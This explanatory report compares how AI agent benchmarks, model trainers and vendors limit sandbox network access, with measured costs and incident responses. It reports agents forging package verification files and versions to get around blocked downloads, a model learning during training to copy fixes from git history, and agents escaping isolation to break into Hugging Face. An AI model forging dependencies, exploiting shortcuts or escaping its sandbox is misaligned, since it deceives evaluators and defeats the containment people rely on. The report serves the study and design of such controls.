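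When blocked downloads kept agents from getting a dependency, some made a fake one. In three tasks, Gemini invented entries in the files that Go uses to verify packages, or edited the shared copies of packages. Opus 5 and Inkling forged a version of a package. These solutions passed in the agents' sandboxes but failed in a clean container, because the forged files weren't part of the submitted code. Companies whose agents work behind a strict allowlist should therefore rerun the agents' tests in a fresh environment.

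*VulnBump* (2026) uses a denylist. Its agents must update vulnerable dependencies without breaking a project, and the published fix is often on GitHub. The benchmark blocks GitHub and several sites that serve copies of GitHub's files, but leaves the rest of the web open.

Even this short list affects legitimate work. Agents can't read release notes on GitHub to see what changed between versions of a dependency. The researchers also had to install some build tools in advance, and they exempted two projects from the host block because setting them up required files from GitHub.

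*OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents a saved copy of the web, with pages as they stood on 1 October 2026, and no other network access. Agents can search and open these pages, which are the same for every model. They can read a forum answer, for example, but have nowhere to upload data. The saved copy could replace some downloads from paste sites and file-sharing hosts, but only if it includes the right file, and it can't replace uploads or tunnels.

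### How model trainers restrict the network

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. If copying the answer works once, the model may learn to do it routinely. Liu and colleagues, who made the Arctic-SWE training system, saw this happen with answers left in the git history. The share of attempts in which the model looked beyond the starting commit rose from about 5% at training step 10 to 99% by step 200.

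With both the network and the history open, a model succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% when both were sealed. Of the 39 successes with both open, 19 involved a shortcut. The model took the fix from the history in 17 and fetched source code online in seven, sometimes doing both. Closing only the network would have left most of the shortcuts available.

Arctic-SWE therefore removes the history and blocks direct internet access, apart from a package proxy and the connection to the training system. It enforces the block where the agent can't change it, because an agent can delete the settings that route programs through a proxy. Each sandbox also tries to reach a forbidden address when it starts, and the run ends immediately if the sandbox connects. GitLab chose instead to let an agent run when its sandbox fails.

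Trainers also run agents on a scale that could burden other people's servers. Reflection, an AI company, generated over 100 million attempts in about four weeks for its Beam model. If each attempt had made one request to a public package registry, the registry would have averaged about 41 requests a second. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the volume of requests as one reason to limit access, alongside harmful actions by agents and shortcuts to a high score. Reflection's system logs requests by sandbox and can send package requests to internal copies.

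Other trainers set the limits for each task. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes DeepSeek's training environment, gives an example that permits PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, but blocks npm. The limits can change between stages of a task. *Avalon-M1* turns the network off where possible and otherwise starts from preset groups of registries. One preset covers Hugging Face's file servers, so its developers treat Hugging Face as an ordinary source of dependencies, although Boundary-Bench's strict policy blocked it.

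### What changed after July 2026?

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists responses including network and access protections across its research systems, tighter confinement of running code, regular automated security tests and better monitoring. These measures concern OpenAI's own research, not the network settings its customers choose.

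Between July and November, Anthropic changed its settings for cloud sessions, but its documentation doesn't link the changes to the break-in. In July, Anthropic called the default level "Trusted".

By November, Anthropic had renamed it "Limited", with a box for package managers ticked. Existing environments kept the same access. The default list had also gained `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, where any Cloudflare customer can store files, so an agent could upload data to one more place.

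In July, an agent could push only to its current working branch on GitHub. By November, Anthropic's proxy had dropped that limit but had begun refusing all requests to GitHub's GraphQL interface. This blocks common commands for handling issues and pull requests, though Claude Code's built-in GitHub tools can still do much of that work.

Anthropic also documents a way to recover from a false block. If a user changes the network setting, the change applies to a running session within about a minute, so the agent can continue without restarting.

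### Stated reasons and measured costs

The companies' stated reasons explain why they limit network access, but not how strict the limits are. GitHub, for example, restricts its Copilot cloud agent because unexpected behaviour or malicious instructions could lead it to leak code. That is a good reason for a firewall, but it doesn't determine whether the firewall should allow 70 domains or 200.

A few organisations have measured some of the drawbacks of network limits. In *Sandman*, controls on incoming and outgoing traffic raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. This delay matters little to a developer whose agent works for an hour, but it doesn't include the time agents lose to blocked requests.

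Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring lost task success. They found that nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (1.8%) couldn't be graded offline. Models solved each of the nine in runs with network access, but every offline attempt timed out. The tests for these tasks post data to httpbin.org, post to a pastebin service or check live web links. Counting all nine as failures would have lowered the highest possible score by 1.8 percentage points, and paste sites would have accounted for only part of that drop.

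The agents may have written good code for these nine tasks, but the tests needed the internet, so Liu and colleagues removed the tasks from their results. A company can't always exclude such tasks. If its test suite contacts a paste site, blocking the request will make the tests fail however good the agent's code is.

Davidovich and colleagues, who are outside Anthropic, found a 1.8-point loss when they introduced an allowlist based on Claude Code's, along with other restrictions. This is the closest measurement of the effect of a vendor's preset list. In its documentation, Anthropic gives no figure of its own and doesn't say whether a loss of that size would be acceptable.
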